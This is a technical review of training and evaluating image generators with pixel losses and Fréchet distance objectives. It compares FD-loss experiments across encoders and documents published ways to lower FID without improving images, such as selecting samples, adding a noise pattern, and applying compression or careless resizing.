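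Schwarz and colleagues trained small generators to reproduce ten images of 64 by 64 pixels from ten random codes, using squared pixel error alone. They did this with one set of faces and one set of artificial patterns, which combined a component that varies slowly across the image with an equally strong one that varies quickly. They also varied how the generators enlarge their internal grid to produce the final image.

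On the artificial patterns, a network that enlarged images by smooth interpolation had difficulty reproducing the high-frequency component throughout training. Networks that enlarged them by inserting zeros or reshaping the grid learned both components at about the same speed but tended to leave a checkerboard pattern. Every version did poorly at frequencies where the originals were weak. So part of the error came from the architecture, and squared error was too insensitive to weak components to correct it.

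Adding a second loss on the logarithm of the frequency strengths, which penalises relative rather than absolute errors, removed the excess at the highest frequencies from the artificial patterns but did not improve the pixel score. For the reshaping network, the checkerboard disappeared, but the peak signal-to-noise ratio fell from 38.6 to 36.5. This score is logarithmic, with 10 points corresponding to a tenfold change in squared error, so the drop means that squared error rose by about 60%.

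### Why denoising models stay sharp

Most modern image generators train with squared error and still make sharp pictures, because the error applies to intermediate predictions and not to the finished image.

Liu and colleagues use the version called flow matching. Training mixes a photograph $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$ to make $x_t=(1-t)x_0+tx_1$, which is pure noise at $t=0$ and the clean photograph at $t=1$. The network receives the mixture and predicts the direction from the noise to the photograph, $x_1-x_0$. Under squared error, its best prediction is again a conditional mean:

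$$v^*(x,t)=\mathbb{E}[x_1-x_0\mid x_t=x]$$

At the start, every photograph is possible, so the direction the network predicts leads towards an average of all of them. The sampler takes only a short step in that direction, then runs the network again on the new mixture of noise and image. This mixture fits some photographs better than others, so the next average covers mainly those. By the end, only nearly identical pictures fit the mixture, so their average is sharp.

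In the black-or-white pixel example, if the network is perfect and the sampler takes equal steps, the starting noise determines the result.

| Number of steps | Noise −1 | Noise 0.2 | Noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three starting values end at grey with one step but at black or white with eight, even though each prediction along the way was an average. The trade-off between error and realism still applies. Using the sampler to restore the uncertain pixel would give perfect realism, but with an expected squared error of 0.5.

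The formula also gives more weight to errors at later times $t$. Since $x_1-x_0=(x_1-x_t)/(1-t)$, an error of $e$ in the implied photograph adds $e^2/(1-t)^2$ to the loss, which is $100e^2$ at $t=0.9$. By then the broad shapes are visible in the mixture and mostly fine detail remains uncertain, so this weighting partly makes up for the weak guidance that squared error gives on detail.

### Two moments in pixels and in latent spaces

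Working in pixels offers far less protection when there is no target for each image. With raw pixels in place of features, the Fréchet distance compares only the average image and the covariances between pixel values. Suppose every photograph is reflected around the average image, so that whatever was brighter than average becomes equally darker. The result is close to a set of photographic negatives. Apart from a few values that would fall outside the permitted range, these negatives have exactly the same mean and covariance as the photographs, so the distance between the two sets is zero. The difference is missed because the mean and covariance (the first two moments) don't capture it, not because an encoder has discarded it.

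Testing this at full scale was difficult because the covariance table for 256 by 256 colour pictures has about 19 billion distinct entries. Liu and colleagues avoid building the table by training a second network to estimate the two moments, the mean and covariance. This network is a denoiser whose output is an affine function of its noisy input, meaning a linear map plus a constant. They prove that the best denoiser of this kind determines both moments exactly. Allowing polynomials of degree $n$ would determine the moments up to order $n+1$. An ordinary diffusion network has no such restriction, so it can learn much more than two moments from squared error in pixels.

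They then post-trained generators to match the two moments in raw pixels, in the latent spaces of two autoencoders (SD-VAE and VA-VAE), and in the latent space of RAE, which uses a pretrained representation encoder. FID and FDr6 improved steadily in that order, as the spaces captured more of a picture's content. Generators trained in the less semantic spaces struggled to produce coherent structures, while those trained in RAE's space produced reasonable pictures and reached an FID of 3.13. None of these runs trained on Inception features, so FID was computed with an encoder that training had not used.

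Liu and colleagues conclude that the first two moments can identify the target distribution only in spaces with strong semantics. The experiment supports this less firmly than it might, because each space came with its own pretrained generator. Their list of published results shows how those generators, or versions of them, score in normal multi-step use:

| Space | Generator | Parameters | FID | FDr6 |
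|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | JiT-L | 459 million | 2.59 | 10.73 |
| SD-VAE latents | SiT-XL | 675 million | 2.12 | 8.44 |
| VA-VAE latents | LightningDiT | 675 million | 1.42 | 4.57 |
| RAE latents | RAE-XL | 839 million | 1.16 | 3.26 |

The generators already ranked in the same order before any moment matching, so some of the improvement from space to space may come from their different starting points. All the runs lasted 20 epochs, which may also suit some generators better than others.

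Comparing losses on the same generator avoids part of this problem. Liu and colleagues post-trained JiT-L with the same kind of loss on the features of three encoders, and as a one-step generator it reached an FID of 0.85 and an FDr6 of 2.02. Inception was one of the three, so the low FID is partly a result of training on the features that FID uses, but the average over the three held-out encoders also fell, from 11.8 to 3.1. JiT-L outputs pixels in both experiments, so its failure in the pixel test was due to the loss or the shorter training, not the output space.

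Why features help is less clear. The negatives show that matching two moments in pixels would be insufficient even with perfect estimates. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) instead offers a statistical explanation, that semantic features vary along fewer effective dimensions, so a small batch of images gives a more reliable comparison. Its generator outputs autoencoder latents, and moving the comparison into a semantic feature space reduced FID 39-fold. The evidence comes from one fairly small generator and one autoencoder.

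Earlier work gives some support to this second explanation. Maximum mean discrepancy, an older way of comparing sets, can in principle detect differences in every moment. But Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* that it could not train convincing generators a decade ago. In *Generative Moment Matching Networks* (2015), Li, Swersky and Zemel moved the comparison from the original data to the codes of an autoencoder. *Learning Implicit Generative Models by Matching Perceptual Features* (2019) matched means and covariances of features from pretrained image networks.

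Measuring the distance in pixels can still work if the comparison is more detailed. Salimans, Mensink and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned many-step diffusion models into faster ones by matching the average clean image expected for each noisy image, instead of a single average for the whole collection. Each noisy image narrows down what the clean one could be, so these averages contain much more information than a single one. With up to eight sampling steps, the faster models outperformed the originals on ImageNet, and a large text-to-image version generated high-resolution pictures directly in image space.

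### What pixel objectives protect against

When each output has a reference image, a squared pixel loss rules out the noise-like metamers described earlier, because noise can't be at zero pixel distance from a photograph. It also keeps faint patterns from having outsized effects. Any two patterns with the same total squared size add the same distance to an output that matches its reference, so a pattern matched to an encoder's weights loses its 443-fold advantage.

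Treating all patterns alike is also a weakness. Brightening an entire 256 by 256 picture by 5% of the full range adds the same squared error as painting a white block of about 13 by 13 pixels on a black area. Most people would notice the block, but many would miss the brightening. If the loss is still above zero when training stops, it does not show which kind of error remains or whether any of it was avoidable. For the black-or-white pixel, for example, the lowest possible squared error is 0.25.

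A squared pixel loss compares each output with a reference image, but a one-step generator starts from noise, which has no matching reference, so one would have to be invented. If the noise were paired at random with photographs of dogs, the generator would learn to output the average dog photograph every time.

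## Training experiments with the Fréchet distance as the loss

A distance between two sets of images can be computed without pairing noise inputs with photographs, so a generator that starts from noise can train on it directly. Researchers working on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator competes with a discriminator, tried this early. In McGAN (2017), for example, the generator learned to match the means and covariances of features from real images. The network that extracted those features trained alongside the generator, whereas FID uses a frozen encoder.

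### FID as an addition to a GAN's loss

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj first had to make the calculation fast enough. The slow part was the root of a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns. Their algorithm, FastFID, exploits the fact that a small batch of images can vary in only a few directions. If the centred and suitably scaled features of $m$ generated images form the columns of a matrix $C$, then $\Sigma_g=CC^\top$. The matrices $CC^\top\Sigma_r$ and $C^\top\Sigma_rC$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, but the second has only $m$ rows and columns, so

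$$\mathrm{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_g\Sigma_r}=\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i\big(C^\top\Sigma_rC\big)}$$

With 128 images, this cut the time for one FID calculation from about 12 seconds to 0.23 seconds, which saves about 13 days over 100,000 training steps.

They then trained three GANs with and without FID in the loss, three times each. The FID of 128 images can reach 500, while the discriminator's loss usually stays between -10 and 10. The much larger gradients from FID broke the training, so they rescaled FID at every step to match the size of the discriminator's loss.

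| Generator | Training images | FID, ordinary loss | FID, with FID added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | CIFAR-10, small photographs | 21.81 ± 0.73 | 11.48 ± 0.22 |
| DCGAN | CelebA, faces | 15.67 ± 1.38 | 11.03 ± 0.43 |
| SAGAN | ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels | 129.48 ± 2.38 | 97.64 ± 4.33 |

After training on FID, SNGAN scored better on CIFAR-10 than two newer designs, SAGAN (13.4) and BigGAN (14.73), which had not been trained on it. This gave SNGAN an advantage in the comparison, and Mathiasen and Hvilshøj recommended that researchers label any generator that optimises FID directly.

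In these experiments, the generator was trained to minimise the Fréchet distance to the training photographs, but the reported scores measured its distance to validation photographs. This helps detect overfitting to particular training photographs, but not overfitting to Inception's features, because Inception was used to compute both distances.

### Beaks, heads and artefacts

To isolate FID's effect on pictures, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj took a BigGAN trained for 100,000 steps, discarded its discriminator and minimised FID alone. They kept the noise inputs fixed and trained only the generator's first two layers. All 64 pictures they followed changed visibly, so the generator was not lowering FID by altering a few pixels. A bird without a beak gained something like a beak every time they repeated the experiment, and a dog without a head gained ears, eyes or a head.

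Some of the dogs gained two heads. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj suggest that the average number of heads in a collection may be right no matter which animals have them. The covariance term need not prevent this either. Suppose a feature counts heads. Of every ten real photographs, eight show one head, one shows a dog from behind with no head visible, and one shows two dogs. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.45. If a generator makes nine dogs with one head and one with none, its mean is 0.9, its standard deviation is 0.3, and the distance is about 0.03. Giving one of the nine a second head reduces the distance to zero.

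Two other generators, Glow and SNGAN, developed artefacts that Mathiasen and Hvilshøj called unrealistic. They trained Glow on FID together with its usual likelihood loss. SNGAN developed the artefacts after they removed its discriminator 1,000 steps into training. It had shown none with the discriminator in place, so Mathiasen and Hvilshøj proposed that a discriminator learns to detect such artefacts and penalises the generator for them.

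BigGAN had no discriminator during FID training either, yet its pictures often improved. It had trained for a hundred times as many steps as SNGAN before FID became the loss, and only two of its layers could change after that. Both differences would have helped keep its pictures plausible, although the experiments did not test them separately. The evidence for improvement is also thin, because it rests on the researchers' own inspection of 64 pictures, of which they discuss two in detail. They concluded that when FID training helps "remains unclear".

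Jung and Keuper (2021), in *Internalized Biases in Fréchet Inception Distance*, examined how reliably FID ranks GANs and found that it did not align with human perception. Replacing Inception with other image classifiers did not solve the problem, because each one biased the ranking in a different way. Their result concerns ranking finished generators, not training on the score.

### Why one batch is too small

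A batch usually shows less variety than the generator can produce, and a generator that trains on the batch's own Fréchet distance will learn the wrong amount of variety. Suppose a feature of real images is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The generator has the right mean and a standard deviation of $s$, and each batch contains two images. The expected distance between a batch and the real images is

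$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FD}]=s^2-\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,s+1$$

A perfect generator, with $s=1$, scores 0.87. The lowest score is 0.68, at $s\approx0.56$, so training would push the generator to produce only slightly more than half of the real variation.

A batch of 1,024 images is too small to estimate the Fréchet distance accurately over Inception's 2,048 features, though it would be enough for a single feature. The images can vary along at most 1,023 directions in the feature space. When Yang and colleagues post-trained pMF-B on Inception features using only the current batch of 1,024, FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84, and so did the scores from all the other encoders.

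Mathiasen and Hvilshøj had improved FID with batches of only 128, but their GANs started much further from the real images, where even a distorted estimate of the distance can still move the generator in a useful direction. They were also trained with a discriminator. For a generator that starts at 3.31, the distortion is large compared with the remaining distance.

### How FD-loss pools its features

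Yang and colleagues' method, FD-loss, uses a large pool of generated images to estimate the Fréchet distance but sends gradients through only the newest ones.

1. Before training, compute the mean and covariance of the real features, and fill the pool with features from 50,000 images made by the untouched generator.
2. Generate a batch of 1,024 images and compute their features.
3. Combine these features with the pool and calculate the Fréchet distance between the combined set and the real images.
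4. Work backwards through the current batch only, treating all older features as constants, and adjust the generator.
5. Add the new features to the pool, and remove the oldest ones or reduce their weight.

One version of the pool is a queue that stores the features themselves. The other stores only running averages of the features and of their products:

$$\mu_t=\beta\mu_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad M_t=\beta M_{t-1}+(1-\beta)M_{\text{batch}},\qquad \Sigma_t=M_t-\mu_t\mu_t^\top$$

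Here $M_{\text{batch}}$ is the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ over the batch. At $\beta=0.999$, the current batch contributes one thousandth of the total.

The loss also divides the distance by its current value plus 0.01, with the divisor held constant. Halving the distance from 3.2 to 1.6 therefore counts about as much as halving it from 0.8 to 0.4, and the gradient does not shrink merely because the distance is small.

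After the first step, the training uses no real photographs, and the generator learns about real images only from the stored means and covariances. These statistics cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes together, so the loss doesn't measure whether an image matches its label. If the generator swapped its dog and cat images between labels, the distance would stay the same.

### Queue length and old images

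A larger pool gives a more accurate estimate, but the generator changes during training, so the older images no longer represent it. Suppose the real images have an average feature value of 4, and the older images in the pool average 6. Even after the generator's new images average 4, the pooled average stays above 4, so the gradient pushes the newest images below 4.

Yang and colleagues varied the pool while training pMF-B on Inception for 50 epochs. The table's last column averages the published ratios for the other five encoders, which were all held out in these runs.

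| Pool | FID | FDr6 | Average FDr of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 3.31 | 13.70 | 16.0 |
| Current batch only | 3.84 | 17.06 | 20.0 |
| Queue of 5,000 | 1.05 | 11.89 | 14.1 |
| Queue of 50,000 | 0.89 | 10.91 | 13.0 |
| Queue of 100,000 | 0.93 | 11.15 | 13.3 |
| Queue of 500,000 | 1.22 | 17.67 | 21.1 |
| Running average, $\beta=0.999$ | 0.81 | 10.81 | 12.9 |

With a queue of 500,000, FID was still much better than the original generator's, but FDr6 was worse. During training, the distance grew when measured with ConvNeXt, MAE, SigLIP and CLIP, and shrank slightly with DINOv2. Yang and colleagues took this as an early sign that FID can mislead.

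The long queue gave the generator a poor gradient, and FID was less sensitive to the damage than most of the other scores. The problem was not that training minimised FID too thoroughly, since the run with a queue of 50,000 reached a lower FID and also scored better with every other encoder.

Yang and colleagues attribute the damage to stale features, but age can't be the whole explanation. At 1,024 images per step, a queue of 500,000 holds images from the last 488 steps. In the running average at $\beta=0.999$, about 61% of the weight is on images older than that, yet this setting gave the lowest FID of all. The difference may be that a queue keeps every image at full weight and then drops it abruptly, while a running average reduces each image's weight gradually.

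### Training on one encoder and scoring with six

Yang and colleagues next kept the running average fixed and changed the encoder. Each row below shows pMF-B after 50 epochs of training with the encoder named at the left. The score from that encoder is in bold.

| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | FDr6 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not post-trained | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 | 3.31 |
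| Inception | **0.48** | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 | 0.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | **0.34** | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 | 1.64 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | **2.11** | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 | 4.89 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | **1.11** | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 | 6.42 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | **3.61** | 10.84 | 5.85 | 7.71 |

Training to minimise the Fréchet distance measured by Inception improved the scores from all six encoders. This is the clearest evidence that minimising a Fréchet distance can do more than improve the score from the encoder used in training. The gains were uneven, though, with the Inception ratio falling by 76% and the CLIP ratio by only 10%.

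Training on SigLIP more than doubled FID, to 7.71, which would normally count as serious damage, but it reduced FDr6 to 5.85, the lowest in the table. Yang and colleagues judged from samples that the generators trained on newer encoders produced objects with better structure than the one trained on Inception, despite their higher FID. If they are right, choosing the generator with the lowest FID would mean choosing worse pictures. They also thought all the post-trained generators, including the Inception one, looked better than the original.

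FDr6 exaggerates the contrast because it includes the encoder used for training. In the SigLIP run, the ratio under SigLIP fell from 31.03 to 3.61, which accounts for 58% of the fall in the total. A fairer test leaves out each run's training encoder and compares the ratios under the other five with their starting values, but the result then depends on the type of average. A plain average gives more weight to encoders with large ratios, as FDr6 does, while halving the ratio under any encoder lowers a geometric mean by the same proportion.

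| Trained on | Other five encoders, plain average | Other five encoders, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | −20% | −26% |
| ConvNeXt | −37% | −43% |
| DINOv2 | −32% | −14% |
| MAE | −43% | −23% |
| SigLIP | −38% | −16% |

Every run improved on both averages, so the gains from all five losses carried over to other encoders to some extent. However, Inception ranks last by the plain average but second by the geometric mean. The numerical evidence that it is a poor training target is therefore less clear than it appears from FDr6, and much of the remaining evidence is how the samples looked to Yang and colleagues.

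The individual scores, before averaging, differ with the architecture of the training encoder. Inception and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, and training on either improved all six scores. The other three training encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. Training on any of them made the Inception ratio worse. Encoders with similar architectures may be sensitive to some of the same things. If so, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between dissimilar ones. Like SigLIP, CLIP is a transformer that learned from pictures with text, which may help explain why training on SigLIP cut CLIP's ratio by more than half.

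Some of the improvement in FID came from greater variety. Researchers measure variety with recall, the share of real images that lie close to some generated image in feature space, and fidelity with precision, the share of generated images that lie close to some real one. Over 100 epochs of Inception training, pMF-B's recall rose from 0.52 to 0.67 and its precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Real validation photographs score 0.66 on recall and 0.75 on precision, so training brought the generated collection closer to real photographs on both measures, even though a smaller share of its images lay close to a real one.

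### Turning a many-step generator into a one-step one

Yang and colleagues tested nine generators, three sizes from each of three families. When they used Inception as the training encoder, FID fell to between 0.72 and 0.79 for all nine. FDr6 also fell for the six pMF and iMF generators, which already generated images in one step, but it appeared to rise for the three JiT generators.

| Generator | FID before | FID after | FDr6 before | FDr6 after |
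|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 3.71 | 0.76 | 15.65 | 22.48 |
| JiT-L | 2.59 | 0.73 | 10.73 | 12.75 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 |

The "before" scores come from the original JiT taking 50 steps, and the "after" scores come from a one-step version. The far lower training distance and worse broader score therefore don't directly demonstrate the problem. Training started from JiT used in a single step, which it was never designed for. In that setting, JiT-L had an FID of 291.59 and an FDr6 of 214.75.

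From that starting point, 50 epochs of Inception training brought JiT-L's FDr6 down to 12.86, and its scores improved greatly under every encoder. CLIP's ratio, for example, fell from 170.71 to 25.29, slightly below the 50-step original's 25.82. The one-step generator still did not fully match the original on most of the held-out scores, but this doesn't show that minimising the Inception distance drove those scores up.

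A comparison among one-step versions of JiT-L removes the difference in steps, because they all started from the same network and trained for the same 50 epochs. The version trained on Inception had the lowest FID, 0.77, and the highest FDr6, while the version trained on SigLIP had an FID of 5.10 and an FDr6 of 9.04. Here the choice of scoring encoders matters even more than it did for pMF-B. Leaving out both Inception and SigLIP gives the following:

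| Trained on | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | CLIP | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 2.57 | 7.34 | 15.28 | 25.29 | 12.6 |
| SigLIP | 2.79 | 4.86 | 27.68 | 13.68 | 12.3 |

SigLIP's advantage almost disappears, because it came largely from SigLIP's own ratio. Each version does better on two of the four neutral encoders. Yang and colleagues saw artefacts in some of the converted pictures and suggest that Inception alone might not be strong enough for the task, but they found the pictures from the MAE-trained and SigLIP-trained versions compelling. Yet the SigLIP-trained version has a ratio of 27.68 when measured with MAE, more than three times that of the 50-step original, so a generator whose pictures look good to its makers can still score very badly on an encoder that wasn't used to train it.

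Yang and colleagues also converted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image generator with 2.5 billion parameters, from 56 network runs per image to one by training on three encoders together. They did this twice. With three million realistic photographs from the web as the reference, the results tended towards photorealism. With 60,000 stylised pictures made by GPT-4o, they looked like illustrations. A low distance therefore means that the generated images resemble the chosen reference collection, not necessarily that a user would consider them good. In the examples Yang and colleagues report, the pictures still recognisably followed their prompts, although the loss never compared a picture with its prompt. They give no scores for this.

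### A run in which two scores diverged

Gao and colleagues post-trained JiT-B on Inception features and measured it at several points during training, which avoided the comparison with a many-step original. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, the Inception FDr fell by 29.4% while the CLIP FDr rose by 8.5%. The loss, the architecture and the single-step sampling were the same throughout, so none of them can explain the divergence. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that further reducing the training distance can worsen other measures.

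Gao and colleagues use the name "Fréchet hacking" when the target distance keeps falling while the pictures and other scores stall or get worse. Elsewhere in the paper, they also use it for generators whose held-out scores improve, but much more slowly than the target. Inception training on pMF-B fits this milder description, yet it improved every score and, by Yang and colleagues' account, the pictures too. Stopping that run because of the gap between Inception and CLIP would have meant giving up a better generator. Only a held-out score that starts to rise, as in the JiT-B run, is a reason to stop.

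The JiT-B result comes from only one generator, one training encoder and one held-out encoder over a single stretch of training. JiT-B is the smallest of its family and had the highest FDr6 after Inception training of the nine generators Yang and colleagues tested. JiT generators also train at ten times pMF's learning rate. The 8.5% rise in CLIP's distance reflects how CLIP represents the generated images as a collection, and people may or may not notice a difference in the pictures.

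The timing is another reason for doubt. Gao and colleagues' standard training lasts 125,000 steps, and the learning rate falls along a cosine curve. If this run followed the same schedule, the learning rate at step 75,000 was still more than a third of its peak, and CLIP's score could have recovered as the updates became smaller.

### Whether longer training does harm

Yang and colleagues report results for two lengths of training for some generators, and the scores were no worse after the longer training. Extending Inception training from 50 to 100 epochs lowered pMF-B's FID from 0.81 to 0.77 and its FDr6 from 10.81 to 10.66. For JiT-L, FID fell from 0.77 to 0.73 and FDr6 from 12.86 to 12.75. Inception contributes very little to FDr6, so the other encoders must account for most of the improvement in it. These scores were measured at the end of complete runs, so a temporary rise in the middle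 would not appear in them. The second 50 epochs also improved the scores far less than the first 50.

Gao and colleagues extended a JiT-B run that trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE together, adding enough steps to match the computing time of their own method. They obtained a worse outcome.

| JiT-B trained on three encoders | FID | Average FDr of the three training encoders | FDr3 (held out) |
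|---|---|---|---|
| Standard length | 1.00 | 2.6 | 8.45 |
| Extended | 1.71 | 6.8 | 8.63 |

The middle column follows from the published FDr6 and FDr3. After the extension, the average score for the training encoders, which the loss was supposed to lower, more than doubled, while the held-out score rose by only 2%. In Fréchet hacking, the training distance would have kept falling. Here the optimisation itself went wrong, and anyone monitoring the training distance would have noticed. The run shows a risk of training for too long, but it doesn't support the idea that a falling distance conceals the harm.

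Descriptions of the images also conflict. Gao and colleagues write that FD-loss introduces pronounced visual artefacts, and illustrate this with samples from JiT-L. Yang and colleagues describe their strongest one-step versions of JiT-L as visually comparable or superior to the 50-step original. They could both be right, because Gao and colleagues judged printed samples against those from the newer method, while Yang and colleagues judged them against those from the original generator. The images may have defects that a better loss would remove and still be an improvement on the original generator's.

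## Deliberate attempts to lower the score without better images

Ordinary post-training changes many aspects of the images at once, so people can disagree about whether the result looks better. Some researchers have instead set out to lower a score without improving the images, which they call an attack on the score. A successful attack proves that unimproved or even ruined images can score well, and that at least one procedure produces them. It doesn't prove that ordinary training produces them, because the attacker chooses the starting point, the permitted changes or the learning rate to expose a weakness.

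### One noise pattern for every image

Gao and colleagues froze the small generator pMF-B and optimised a single noise pattern, added to every picture it made, solely to lower FID. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, although the high-frequency noise was clearly visible.

If the encoder were linear, the pattern would shift the features of every image by the same amount. This could correct an error in the features' mean but would leave their covariance unchanged. Inception is not linear, so a fixed pattern can also alter the covariance.

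Ordinary training on Inception features lowered the same generator's FID by 2.50, to 0.81. The noise pattern lowered it by 0.75, or 30% as much, by changing every image in the same way. A fall in FID of this size therefore doesn't guarantee that any picture has improved. Gao and colleagues don't report the strength of the noise, scores from other encoders or ratings by people, so the printed examples are the only evidence that the pictures got worse.

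### Inception Score and a hundredfold learning rate

Yang and colleagues let the generator itself change. They trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores at 100 times their usual learning rate, as a stress test. One of those scores was the Inception Score, which uses the classifier's predicted class probabilities instead of its features:

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big)$$

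Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the list of class probabilities for image $x$, and $p(y)$ is the average of these lists over all images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one list differs from another and is zero if they are identical. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes.

Suppose there are two classes, each containing half of the pictures. If the classifier gives the right class a probability of 100% for every picture, the score is 2. At 90% the score is 1.44, and at 50% it is 1. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the maximum is 1,000.

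Unlike FID, the Inception Score is not a distance, since its formula does not use real images and a higher score is better. Real photographs score far below the maximum because many of them are ambiguous to the classifier. Their score of 232 is equivalent to the classifier being split evenly among about four classes per picture, if its predictions overall cover all the classes evenly. A generator can score higher than real photographs by making pictures that are easier to classify.

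| Images | FID | Inception Score | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 232.2 | 1.00 |
| pMF-B before post-training | 3.31 | 254.6 | 13.70 |
| pMF-B after ordinary training on Inception | 0.81 | 294.5 | 10.81 |
| pMF-B after ordinary training on SigLIP | 7.71 | 399.4 | 5.85 |
| pMF-B after the stress test | 2.09 | 660 | 50.66 |

After the stress test, both Inception-based scores were better than at the start, but the pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours. FDr6 almost quadrupled. The average ratio for the five encoders other than Inception rose from 16.0 to about 60.5, so any of the usual broader checks would have revealed the damage.

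The run combined an extreme learning rate with a score that isn't a distance, and either could have ruined the pictures, so it was not a clean test of training on a distance. Its FID also ended well above the 0.81 that ordinary training reached. Yang and colleagues mention similar variants from their early experiments that also looked poor, with FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1 and Inception Scores between 500 and 900. The variants near 0.9 are more worrying because their FID was almost as good as that of a successful run.

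A high Inception Score alone is not a sign of damage. The SigLIP-trained generator scored far above real photographs, and Yang and colleagues preferred its pictures to those of the Inception-trained generator.

### Choosing among finished images

An attacker can lower FID without changing any images, by choosing which ones to include in the calculation. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, using StyleGAN2 models trained separately on faces, cats, cars, places and dogs.

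"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" first examined which parts of an image affect FID most. It did this by adding one generated image to a set of 49,999 and tracing that image's influence on FID back to its regions. For faces, the most influential regions usually lay outside the face, on objects such as seat belts and bow ties. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, and the Inception features that FID compares are one linear step away from ImageNet class scores, so they respond to whatever ImageNet objects are in the picture.

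This suggests an easy way to lower FID. Suppose one feature is 1 if a picture contains a seat belt and 0 if it doesn't, and that 10% of real pictures but only 4% of generated ones contain a belt. The standard deviations are 0.3 and about 0.196, so the distance on this feature is $0.06^2+0.104^2\approx0.014$. Out of 250,000 generated pictures, 10,000 contain a belt. If an attacker keeps 5,000 of these and 45,000 of the others, 10% of the remaining pictures contain a belt and the distance falls to zero, although the faces are no better than before.

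In their simpler attack, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues ran Inception on 50,000 real pictures and counted how often each ImageNet class was the top prediction. They then drew generated pictures at random and discarded any whose top class had already reached its count from the real pictures. This lowered FID by about 10%.

The stronger attack started with 250,000 generated pictures (25,000 for dogs) and gave each one a weight. Gradient descent adjusted only the weights to minimise the FID of the weighted set. The final 50,000 pictures were drawn at random with the weights as probabilities, so the same picture could appear more than once.

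| StyleGAN2 trained on | FID, random choice | FID, top classes matched | FID, optimised choice | Optimised choice, change under ResNet-50 | Optimised choice, change under CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 | −37.0% | −4.3% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 7.37 | 3.05 | −41.8% | −10.7% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 5.17 | 2.11 | −33.1% | −5.4% |
| Places | 12.96 | 11.76 | 3.59 | −38.5% | −11.1% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 9.39 | 5.92 | −17.1% | −4.9% |

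The last two columns give the change in the Fréchet distance when it is computed with other encoders. The distance fell substantially with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, but much less with CLIP, which was trained on captions. Agreement between two encoders trained on the same classes is therefore weak evidence that the images improved.

An optimised choice might discard the worst pictures, which would be a real improvement. To check, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared the pictures with the smallest 10% of weights with those with the largest 10%. Both groups contained realistic pictures and pictures with clear artefacts, in roughly equal proportions. They concede that the set may have improved slightly, but a 60% fall in FID should be obvious, and their randomly drawn samples showed no such change.

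They also tested directly whether the classes were responsible, by matching only which classes were among Inception's top $N$ predictions for each picture, rather than the features. For faces, FID fell steeply as $N$ increased and levelled off slightly above the result of the full attack. Matching the same number of classes from the middle of the list had much less effect.

The selected sets did resemble the real collections more closely in one respect, since the right proportion of pictures contained belts, ties and so on. That proportion is part of what FID measures, but it does not indicate how well the faces are drawn.

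### Compression and careless resizing

JPEG compression saves space by storing fine detail and colour less precisely, though the change is usually too small for people to notice. A quality setting controls how much is lost. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu saved real photographs of faces at a JPEG quality of 75 and compared them with the uncompressed originals. The two sets looked the same, but the FID between them was 20.96, compared with about 3 for faces generated by StyleGAN2.

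Compressing the generated images can also lower FID. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of churches stored as JPEGs of quality 75. Saving the generator's images as JPEGs of quality 87 lowered their FID from 4.00 to 3.48. For a generator trained on uncompressed photographs of faces, compression only raised FID.

So the gain came from imitating the compression in the training photographs. FID correctly measured the two sets as more alike, but people don't want compression artifacts in pictures of churches.

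Careless resizing can also lower the score. Inception takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so larger ones must be shrunk first. Good software blurs the picture slightly before discarding pixels, because otherwise fine detail turns into jagged edges and false patterns. With proper resizing of both real and generated faces, StyleGAN2 had an FID of 2.98. When Parmar and colleagues simply dropped pixels from both sets, FID fell to 2.68. On a collection of painted and sculpted faces, it fell from 65.32 to 55.09. The generated pictures hadn't changed, but the poor resizing destroyed some of the detail that distinguished them from real ones.

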